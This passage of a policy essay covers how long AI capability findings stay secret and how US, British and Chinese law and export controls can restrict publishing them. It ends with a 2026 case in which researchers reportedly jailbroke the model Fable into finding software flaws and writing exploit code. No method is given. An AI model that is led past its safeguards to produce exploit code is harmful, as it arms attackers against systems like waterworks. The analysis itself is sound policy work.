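Neither study covers AI capability findings, so deciding which one is the better guide takes some judgement. A prompt that gets past a chatbot's safeguards is more like the flaws in Herr and colleagues' data, because thousands of people are trying similar prompts on the same product. A method that requires fine-tuning and a specialist's knowledge of biology may stay secret longer, as RAND's exploits did.

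### Discovery with language models

Both studies also predate language models that could search for flaws on request. In April 2026, on a public mailing list about open-source security, Jacob Bachmeyer argued that people should treat any flaw found with a language model as already public, because a model will give a similar result to the next person who asks a similar question. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, replied that independent groups using such models were reporting the same flaws to his team within the embargo period. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer (greg k-h, 2026), added that the kernel project was receiving duplicates within the few days it takes to merge a fix. In May, Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in the file-sharing software Samba were reported more than once.

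That is well above the 12.7 percent that Herr and colleagues reported, but the comparison is rough. Bagnall's estimate covers valid security bugs in general, while theirs covers mostly serious ones. Some of Bugcrowd's figures in 2017 were also nearly as high as Bagnall's. He gives no time window, but if all of Samba's duplicates arrived within 90 days, the half-life would be about 150 days, close to the 120 in the illustrative example. Lang and greg k-h report that quick rediscovery happens but give no rates.

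Two evaluators who have never heard of each other could easily make the same capability finding, even if they work in different countries. If both ask the same model to suggest ways of drawing out a dangerous ability, they may get similar suggestions.

Bagnall also gives a reason to keep coordinating fixes. Language models make it easier to work back from a patch or an announcement to an attack, so releasing a fix before everyone is ready to install it has become more dangerous. This is consistent with figures from the security company VulnCheck, reported in *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026), in which the median time from a flaw's disclosure to its first confirmed exploitation fell from 120 days to 80 in a year.

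Frequent rediscovery doesn't necessarily lead to frequent attacks. VulnCheck traced 1,061 flaws from the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery and found confirmed exploitation of only 14, about the same rate as for flaws in general. That count omits undetected attacks. Still, a second finder who reports a flaw privately does little damage to an embargo, and counts in the formula as one more holder.

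### GPT-2 and LLaMA

The best-known early attempts to restrict access in AI concerned models themselves. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to mass-produce misleading text, and released only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, an approach Wasil and colleagues call staged release. In August, before the full release, two recent Brown University graduates released their own model the same size as the full GPT-2. OpenAI had published a paper describing how GPT-2 worked, and outsiders needed only about six months to build something close to it.

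In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, and Meta could not recall the copies. Even if vetting makes each recipient fairly reliable, a leak becomes likely when there are enough recipients. A thousand people who each have a 0.1 percent chance of leaking would keep a secret only 37 percent of the time. An elicitation method would be even easier to leak than a model, since it may fit on one page and a recipient can remember it without copying a file.

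### What the open-weight lag measures

People in any country can download an open-weight model and test it however they like without the developer watching. The time an open-weight model takes to match a leading closed one could therefore serve as a rough estimate of how long a finding about the closed model will stay secret.

By December 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had released v3.2, an open-weight model that Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* described as only slightly behind the top American ones. DeepSeek's documentation mentioned no safety tests before release, although the company may have run some. Transformer thought v3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. The release still shows the unilateralist's curse operating between countries, because American developers' caution did not stop a developer in China from publishing weights.

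A finding may stay secret for less time than open models take to catch up with closed ones. If the finding came from a closed model that is on sale, an outsider can repeat the experiment on it the same day. Someone with better prompts or tools may also get the same result from an older model.

A finding may stay secret for longer than it takes open models to match closed ones on general tests. An open model that matches a closed one on those tests may be weaker at the particular task in the finding, such as attacking industrial control software. Even if it is just as good, somebody has to think of the experiment and have the skill to run it. A capability could go unnoticed in a widely used model for a long time, as the Heartbleed bug did in OpenSSL.

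The lag is more useful for estimating how long the developer's safeguards will protect anyone. While only a closed model has the capability, its developer can block the prompts described in the finding and ban users who try them. Once an open model has it, a published method may work on every downloaded copy, and nobody can withdraw them. The waterworks should therefore aim to have its own defences ready before a comparable open model arrives, even if the embargo still holds.

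## Domestic bans on publication

Country A can compel the waterworks researcher, but its own law determines whether it may stop her from publishing. Suppose A is the United States and she works alone, with no security clearance and no contract with the government or the developer. She found the hole in the pump software with a model that anyone can buy. In that case, very little American law prevents her from publishing.

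### Secrecy by agreement

Most secrecy in the US government rests on executive orders. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* explains that information becomes secret under these orders only when an official decides it should. It must also belong to the government or be under its control. People who want access need a clearance and usually sign an agreement, which courts enforce strictly. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the earnings from a memoir by Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, because he had not submitted it for the review he had agreed to. The government did not claim in that case that the book contained secrets.

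A government can silence its own testers fairly easily. In 2026, officials halted CAISI's reports with an instruction, without needing a court order. They can also require silence from a private evaluator as a condition of a contract or of access to classified material, subject to any legal protections for whistleblowers.

The researcher hasn't agreed to any restrictions, and the government doesn't own her results. If she sends officials a copy, they can classify their own analysis of it, but probably not the original on her computer.

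The Espionage Act also applies to people without a clearance. Anyone who has national defense information without authorization, and has reason to believe it could injure the United States, faces up to ten years in prison for willfully passing it to someone not entitled to receive it. Justice William Douglas argued in 1971 that this provision doesn't cover publication by the press, because Congress expressly mentioned publishing in other sections of the same law. Other justices disagreed. The dispute matters little for the researcher, because she produced the information herself and the government never held it.

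### Nuclear weapons data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress replaced with a new version in 1954, restricts even people who never agreed to secrecy. It creates a category called Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, this covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Lawyers call this information "born classified" because the restriction applies from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has no connection with the government.

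The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* covers anyone who has such data, "lawfully or unlawfully". A person who passes it on in order to injure the United States can go to prison for life. A person also commits an offence by disclosing it with reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The government may ask a court for an injunction.

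An early bill for the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would have left basic science free to publish and restricted only related technical information. The line between the two proved difficult to draw, and the final Act covered both. AI evaluators have a similar problem with elicitation techniques when they try to separate results from methods.

Later regulations limit how officials apply the Act to private citizens. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can determine that information generated privately in the United States, without a government contract, is Restricted Data, and the determination must be in writing. New information also qualifies only if its release could reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". Quist reports that a secretary first made such a determination about private information in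 June 2001, for a laser process that separates isotopes. These rules fit awkwardly with the Act, because data that is born classified should not need a secretary to decide its status.

The US government has mostly restricted sensitive research and publication by request. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies gave up private research on gas centrifuges at the commission's request.

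The Act doesn't cover vulnerabilities in pump software. But if the researcher had asked the model how to design a nuclear weapon and some of its answers were correct, her transcript might be Restricted Data, even though she had never seen a classified document. Quist notes that a person can create Restricted Data without having the clearance to possess it, so she might not be allowed to keep the transcript. A score, such as seven correct answers out of ten, doesn't reveal a design and would probably fall outside the Act, though an official could argue otherwise because the Act refers broadly to "all information" on weapons design.

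### Patent secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also affects private people, but only if they apply for a patent. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, the patent office shows the defence agencies any application whose publication might harm national security. If an agency concludes that it would, the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. In peacetime an order lasts up to a year, but the agency can renew it annually without limit. An inventor who publishes anyway, or files for a patent abroad without consent, can lose the application and any claim to compensation. A willful violation can also bring a fine and up to two years in prison.

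*Invention Secrecy Activity*, Aftergood's compilation of patent office figures, shows 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024. The office imposed 356 new orders that year, compared with 45 in 2020. None of the new orders in 2024 applied to private inventors, compared with 25 the year before.

Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, argues that private inventors get almost no warning, because the list of subjects that can lead to an order is itself secret. A 1971 list, since released, included inflatable boats. Britain has released its own 2008 list with few redactions, which makes Nestor doubt that the American list needs so many. The Act also has a large gap, because American patent law lets an inventor publish an invention up to a year before applying for a patent, so the invention may already be public when an order arrives. A reform that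 took effect in 2013 widened this allowance.

The researcher can avoid the Act by not applying for a patent. Her score and transcripts aren't inventions anyway, though an elicitation tool might be. A company that wants to patent such a tool is therefore more exposed to a secrecy order than an academic who only wants to publish.

### The presumption against prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids publication in advance rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts are particularly suspicious of such orders because they suppress speech before the public can judge it. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court accepted that there could be exceptions, such as for the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime.

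The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). The government tried to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. In an unsigned opinion, the Court held that any prior restraint is strongly presumed invalid and that the government had not justified this one.

The justices disagreed about what could justify an injunction against publishing news. Hugo Black and Douglas thought no danger could. FindLaw's *New York Times v. United States Case Study* describes a narrow exception in another opinion for wartime publications that would inevitably and immediately endanger troops or cause comparable harm. Potter Stewart agreed with the government about some of the documents, but could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation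 or its people. Lawyers often treat Stewart's words as the test, although only one other justice joined his opinion.

Very few AI capability findings would meet the legal standard for a publication ban. A report that a model can find security flaws in pump software may make an attack more likely, but the damage is neither certain nor direct, because somebody still has to choose a target, find a flaw and exploit it. The government would have a stronger case for banning a transcript that contains a working attack on unpatched pumps, because a reader could use it the same day. Even then, it would struggle to justify keeping the ban in place after the pumps were patched.

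Instead of blocking publication in advance, the U.S. government could prosecute the researcher after she publishes. That would avoid the presumption against prior restraint, but the government would still need a statute that makes her publication a crime, and the First Amendment limits such statutes too.

Someone under a patent secrecy order may find it hard to raise these arguments. Nestor found essentially one serious First Amendment challenge to such an order, from inventors of a defence against heat-seeking missiles. They sued after the government had lifted the order, and the court held that they lacked standing because their injury was in the past. But while an order is in force, the inventor can hardly discuss the invention, and the government may be able to keep the evidence out of court as a state secret. The Act has therefore gone largely untested for more than seventy years.

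### *United States v. The Progressive*

In 1979 a judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written it from information he gathered himself. He and his editors wanted to show that official secrecy about the bomb was futile, and they said that everything in the article was already in the public domain.

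In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, federal judge Warren (1979) recounted that the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy on 27 February and asked it to check the technical details. Officials decided that a significant portion was Restricted Data, and on 2 March they offered to help rewrite the article so that it could appear. The magazine's lawyer replied on 7 March that it would publish unless the government obtained a court order. The government sued the next day, and on 9 March Warren temporarily forbade publication.

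Warren then read statements from experts on both sides. Bethe, whose article the commission had cut in 1950, now supported the government and stated that the published literature did not reveal the design Morland described. Warren agreed that the article contained vital concepts that were not public. Some of the material was public, but he thought it took skill to recognise the relevant facts and combine them correctly.

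Warren worried that a medium-sized country could use the article to avoid approaches that don't work and build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not believe that anyone could build one in a basement. One of the documents before him described how French physicists in the late 1930s had overlooked a basic feature of nuclear chain reactions, and nobody in the field noticed for about a year.

The magazine relied on the Pentagon Papers case, but Warren saw important differences. The Pentagon Papers contained historical information, and the government had shown little more than that their publication might embarrass it. Above all, no statute specifically forbade publishing them, whereas the Atomic Energy Act forbade disclosing Restricted Data. He also saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

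Warren then compared the consequences of two possible mistakes. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct that, whereas wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war, which nobody could correct. This was reasonable to consider, but Warren did not estimate how likely the catastrophe was. Without such an estimate, the same argument would justify suppressing almost any finding with a small chance of contributing to mass deaths.

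Warren offered the parties a panel of five mediators: two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge. The parties did not reach an agreement, and he issued a preliminary injunction, an order meant to last until the court could decide the full case.

The injunction bound the magazine and the people working with it, but not Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had researched bomb designs in his spare time. In September the *Madison Press Connection*, a local newspaper, printed a letter from him with essentially the same information. The government dropped the case. On 1 October the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit issued a bare dismissal of the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). The Progressive ran Morland's article as its November cover story.

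The case shows that a judge may stop a private author who has no clearance from publishing, at least if a statute covers the subject and the feared harm is extreme. It doesn't settle whether the Atomic Energy Act's limits on private speech are constitutional, because the injunction was provisional and no appeal court ruled on Warren's reasoning. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that the opinion continues to provide precedent for decisions about classification. Lawyers can cite it, but it binds no other court. Warren added that he would have granted the injunction even without the statute. That remark would interest a government trying to suppress an AI finding, but it carries even less weight because he didn't need it to decide the case.

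The order kept the article out of print for about six months. A similar delay might give the maker of the pump software time to write a patch and waterworks time to install it, so an injunction could be useful even if it eventually fails. But few people in 1979 had the knowledge or patience to reconstruct the design of a hydrogen bomb, whereas anyone with a subscription to the researcher's model can repeat her test, and an injunction against her would suggest that it is worth repeating.

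### Britain

If country A is Britain, the First Amendment does not apply, but the government still needs a law that covers the researcher. The Official Secrets Act 1989 mainly binds intelligence staff, civil servants and government contractors. It also covers people who receive certain kinds of protected information from them, through a leak or in confidence, and then make a damaging disclosure of it. A private evaluator working with AISI might therefore come under the Act, but the researcher would not, because she found the flaw by herself.

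The National Security Act 2023 is broader in that it can apply to people with no official position. But it requires a purpose prejudicial to the safety or interests of the United Kingdom and a link to a foreign power, such as an intention to benefit one. Someone who publishes a paper to warn waterworks meets neither condition.

The government or a company can also ask a court for an injunction to protect confidential information. An order against one newspaper can in effect restrain others, because a publisher who knows about it and deliberately defeats its purpose may be in contempt of court. A British order is therefore wider than the one against *The Progressive*, which left Hansen free to write his letter. But the applicant has to show that the information is confidential and that someone had a duty to keep it confidential. The researcher, who used a public model and received nothing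 in confidence, owes no obvious duty to anyone. For an injunction before trial, the Human Rights Act 1998 also generally requires the applicant to show that it will probably win.

Britain also has Defence and Security Media Advisory (DSMA) notices, in which a committee of officials and media representatives asks editors to seek advice before publishing on certain subjects, including military operations, weapons systems and intelligence work. The notices are not legally binding. They are probably most useful with established news organisations that want to stay on good terms with officials, whereas a researcher who posts on her own website may never have heard of them.

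### China

If country A is China, the researcher has much more to fear. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers science and technology as well as defence and diplomacy, and requires all citizens and organisations to keep state secrets. Secrecy authorities decide whether something is a state secret when this is unclear. The revised law also requires official bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if disclosed. A private person's test of a public model is not automatically a state secret, but officials might decide that it is one, and the researcher would have little prospect of persuading a court to overrule them.

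A more specific Chinese rule clearly applies to part of her work. Regulations from 2021 on security flaws in network products forbid people to publish a flaw before the maker has provided a fix, unless they first assess the need with the maker and report to the authorities. They also forbid giving details of an undisclosed flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the maker. The researcher could not publish the flaw in the pump software straight away, or send her co-author in country B a draft that described it. But the regulations don't expressly forbid her to report that the model can find flaws of this kind, if she leaves out the details.

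The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had also told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. This was not a general ban on publishing, and DeepSeek released the weights of its v3.2 model that December.

### A ban written for AI findings

None of the three countries appears to have a publication ban written specifically for AI capability findings. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 ways to check compliance with a possible international halt to AI development, and one of them is close to such a ban. Organisations judged likely to conduct prohibited research would have to declare themselves, and inspectors could review some of their work before publication. This is only a proposal, and it is aimed more at research that advances AI than at tests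 of what existing models can do. An individual testing a public model might not have to declare herself.

Congress could pass an AI version of the Atomic Energy Act, the statute Judge Robert Warren relied on in 1979 when he barred The Progressive from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Judges could still strike the new law down. When Congress passed the original Act in 1946, most of the secrets it wanted to protect had come out of a government project, but companies and their customers now make many AI findings without officials knowing. The government would have to either discover each result before restricting it or use a definition so broad that many authors couldn't tell whether it covered their work.

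The threat of prison would still deter many people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives what it calls a speculative estimate that, if countries made frontier AI research a crime, the effort going into it would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. That would be a large success for a research ban, because progress depends on how much work people do. But a publication ban that deterred 99 percent of authors could still fail completely, because one remaining author, or a co-author abroad whom the government cannot reach, could make the finding public.

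## Export controls applied to knowledge

A government that cannot punish a co-author abroad can still try to stop the finding from reaching him. Export law in many countries covers information as well as goods. If country A is the United States, the waterworks researcher could need a licence to email her elicitation method to her co-author in country B, although almost no American law prevents her from publishing it.

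### When telling someone is an export

The Export Administration Regulations are the main American rules for civilian technology with military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them, and the State Department has separate rules for weapons. The regulations apply to software and to "technology", which is roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a particular item. Information that doesn't meet this definition is outside the rules, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. The researcher's score is probably outside them, because nobody can build or operate anything with it. Code that attacks the pumps is software, and detailed instructions for writing such code might count as technology.

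Even then, she may not need a licence. Whether she does depends on how the rules classify the item, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for.

If a researcher in Boston explains controlled technology to a French citizen at the next desk, US law treats the conversation as an export to France, known as a deemed export, even though nothing has crossed a border. With a few exceptions, the rule applies to anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and the export is treated as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Boston College's *Key Definitions* lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits among the ways a deemed export can happen. The State Department's rules for weapons are stricter and also count countries whose citizenship the person has given up.

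Deemed exports are easier to police than publication abroad, because the person who needs the licence is usually in the United States. The regulations also apply to the technology once it is overseas. If the co-author in country B passes it to someone in country C, he may need a US licence too, though the United States may have no way of punishing him if he shares it without one.

### Publishing to everyone

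The regulations do not cover published technology. The current rule, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, treats unclassified technology as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website counts, and so does sending a manuscript to a foreign co-author, editor or reviewer if the author intends it to become public once a journal accepts it. The regulations also exclude fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. The present wording of both exclusions comes from a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) issued to clarify its definitions.

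The researcher may therefore need a licence to share her method in confidence with one foreign colleague, but not to make it public. The table assumes that the method is controlled technology and that sending it to the colleague's country requires a licence.

| What she does with the method | Does she need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Posts it on an open website | No |
| Sends it to a foreign co-author in a draft that she means to publish in full | No |
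| Tells an American colleague in the United States, in confidence | No |
| Tells a foreign colleague in the United States, in confidence | Yes, as a deemed export |
| Sends it to a vetted institute abroad that must keep it secret | Yes, as an export |

The exclusions have some logic because the government gains little by controlling what an adversary can already read, and a licence requirement for publishing would be a prior restraint. But they work against embargoes. According to notes in the Bureau of Industry and Security's text, results become subject to the rules once a researcher or company decides to keep them restricted, and can qualify as fundamental research again when the restrictions end. An embargo can thus bring a finding under export control, and lifting the embargo can remove it from control.

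Export controls matter most for schemes that release findings in tiers. The public tier can be shared freely across borders, but foreign readers of the restricted tiers may need a licence as well as the committee's approval. A scientist in Nairobi who applies for Microsoft's restricted toxin data could need one if the data counts as controlled technology, because American technology stays subject to US export regulations wherever it is.

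The rules are less clear about a short embargo. They expressly allow a temporary delay to protect patent rights, and a voluntary review by the US government, but they don't mention a delay to let a company patch its pumps. The researcher could argue that a draft she means to publish in full after 90 days counts as published when she sends it to her co-author, since the definition sets no deadline. She couldn't make that argument about prompts she never intends to publish.

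The exclusion also doesn't cancel a researcher's other obligations. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) includes an official answer about a scientist whose grant required the Department of Energy to clear her paper. Export rules didn't apply to the paper, but she could face penalties under other laws if she published it without clearance.

I doubt many researchers would publish a dangerous method just to avoid a licence application. They are more likely to tell nobody abroad, which leaves foreign defenders uninformed. Governments recognised this problem for software flaws in 2017, when members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement, exempted vulnerability disclosure from its licensing requirements (Virus Bulletin, *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*, 2017). The exemption should help a researcher tell a foreign pump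 maker about a hole in its software. It is less likely to cover a method for making a model find such holes, because no single company can fix that problem.

### Encryption code in the 1990s

In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition, because foreigners could use it to hide messages from American intelligence. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department in 1992 whether he needed a licence to publish it. Officials said he did, and at first required one even for his academic paper about the program. After he sued in 1995, they dropped the requirement for the paper but kept it for the source code, the version of a program that people write and read.

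A federal court in California ruled for Bernstein, and in May 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed. They held that programmers express scientific ideas in source code, and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion without adequate safeguards. The appeal court withdrew that opinion so a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the old ones.

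Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In 1997 the Commerce Department, which had taken over most controls on encryption exports, told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but needed a licence for the electronic version. A lower court ruled against him, but in April 2000 an appeal court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, though judges could also consider what the code does when it runs. The appeal court sent the case back to be reconsidered under the export rules, which had since been relaxed.

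The distinction between paper and disk was easy to exploit. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, in 1991. Copies soon spread abroad, and federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before closing the case in 1996 without charges. Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned printed volumes of a later version, corrected the scanning errors and rebuilt the program. Current regulations still don't cover a printed book of encryption source code but may cover the same code in electronic form, although public source code can now be exempted fairly easily.

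The controls did affect companies. For much of the 1990s, American firms sold foreign customers browsers with deliberately weak encryption, because they wanted to stay in business and couldn't ship their products as printed books. Export law works much better against a company that wants to keep selling something than against an author who wants to give it away. It would therefore constrain an AI developer with foreign customers much more than the waterworks researcher, who is in the same position as Zimmermann.

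### The H5N1 papers

Export law faced a harder test in biology, because the feared harm was a pandemic. In 2011 two teams produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu experiments. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The US government had helped fund both projects.

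In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked the teams and their journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. The board had no power to order this. The journals would consider the request if the government created a way for scientists with a good reason to get the missing details, but nobody set one up in time. A World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing in full after a delay. At the end of March the board looked at revised manuscripts and changed its mind, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's.

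American export law would have complicated the redacted version. Papers open to everyone fell outside the rules, but details available only to vetted laboratories would have counted as restricted results, and sharing them might have required a licence for each foreign recipient.

The Dutch government thought the full version needed a licence as well. It treated sending Fouchier's manuscript to *Science*, an American journal, as an export of sensitive technology under European Union rules. Fouchier threatened to go ahead without permission, then applied under protest. The government granted the licence in April 2012, and *Science* published the paper in June.

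Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that Fouchier had never needed an export licence to publish his work. The European rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, but in September 2013 a district court in Haarlem read both exemptions narrowly because the rules exist to prevent the spread of weapons. It found that Fouchier's work had a practical aim and went beyond what was already public, so he had needed the licence. In July 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam set this judgment aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether scientists must ask permission before they publish.

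Dutch officials required a licence for something that American rules treat as publication. A paper with authors in both countries could therefore need permission from only one government. That government could delay its own author while her co-author submitted the draft from abroad.

The licence also gave Dutch officials a veto and a short delay but no control over who learned the method, because anyone in the world could read the paper once Fouchier had it. Refusing the licence would have had less effect than it seems, because *Nature* had already published Kawaoka's paper in May. The two viruses differed, but that paper showed that airborne spread was possible and how one team had achieved it.

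### Defense Distributed's gun files

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation run by Cody Wilson, posted files for making a plastic pistol on a 3D printer. People downloaded them about 100,000 times within days. The State Department then told the organisation to take them down while officials decided whether posting them required an export licence. Defense Distributed removed the files, but copies were already on other websites.

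Defense Distributed sued in 2015. The next year an appeal court voted two to one against lifting the restriction while the case continued. The majority reasoned that if it wrongly allowed the files, they would stay online permanently, but if it wrongly blocked them, the organisation could post them later. Judge Warren had compared the two mistakes in much the same way in the *Progressive* case. The majority didn't decide whether the restriction violated the First Amendment, but the dissenting judge thought it very probably did.

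In 2018 the government settled with Defense Distributed and agreed to let it publish its files. Several states sued to stop this, and a judge in Seattle blocked the settlement within days of the files going back up. The dispute continued for years, and throughout it the original pistol files were available on sites run by others.

In 2020 the US government moved control of many gun files to the Commerce Department and changed the exclusion for published technology. Posting technology on the internet normally ends export control. But under a special rule still in force in the eCFR, a file that a printer or machine tool can use directly to produce a firearm, or its frame or receiver, remains controlled even after someone posts it.

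Officials could write a similar exception for AI findings, perhaps for a script that automatically gets a model to attack industrial equipment. This would be easier to defend in court than a ban on describing the method in English, because the script does something when a machine runs it. But like the gun rule, it would only keep the file off the websites of Americans who obey the law, and wouldn't remove copies people had already downloaded.

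### The letter of 12 June 2026

A finding about Anthropic's Fable prompted the June 2026 export controls on Fable and Mythos. The controls restricted access to the models but not publication about them.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Unnamed sources in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials on the evening of 11 June that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The sources also described calls from at least five other companies. On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable.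 At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before exporting or transferring either of two AI models to any destination, or to any foreign person "wherever located", including by deemed export, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The requirement would last until further notice. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

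This covered a Canadian in Toronto, a Canadian in Texas and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Even a company that could check its direct users would have had trouble complying. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that a business whose internal software automatically sent requests to one of the models could give a foreign employee access without noticing.

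People who knew about the jailbreak disagreed over how serious it was. The Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic repeated the tests and reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could write the same demonstration.

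Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. That supports Anthropic's account, but Anthropic chose her, and she didn't claim to have seen anything else the government had.

The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. In a second letter on 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick dropped the Mythos licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable in place. Gold reported in CNN's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the department lifted the controls on both models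 on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Fable returned to general use on 1 July, while Anthropic continued to work out with the government who could use Mythos.

### Whether using a model is an export

The letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. Commerce had never used one this broadly before. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), it has sent them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers.

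According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, in the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

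An essay on the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects to the second provision because it concerns particular countries, while the letter covered foreigners from every country. Lutnick also didn't explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

The essay's main objection is that using a model doesn't export it. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, which means that a foreigner learns something about the technology itself. Someone who uses Fable sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights, design or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies have relied on for the view that remote use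 of software isn't an export.

The government would probably point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers do this to its models. If enough answers reveal how to reproduce the model, access might amount to a release. The essay responds by comparing the answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can partly reconstruct source code from object code, but the rules on deemed exports still expressly exclude object code. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing a chatbot's answers one.

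I find this persuasive for ordinary users. It doesn't help Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, and the essay accepts that access to weights probably is a release. The essay also suggests, less convincingly, that Fable might qualify as published because so many people could use it. If using Fable reveals nothing about the underlying technology, letting the public use it doesn't publish that technology.

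Commerce could have restricted certain answers instead of the models. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests that some of a model's answers might be controlled technology, for instance if they contain information needed to carry out cyberattacks. A foreign user certainly receives the answer, so there would be no dispute about whether a release had happened. A rule limited to such answers would also have left Fable available for everything else. But the letter covered the models and didn't identify any dangerous answers or the controlled items they would help someone develop.

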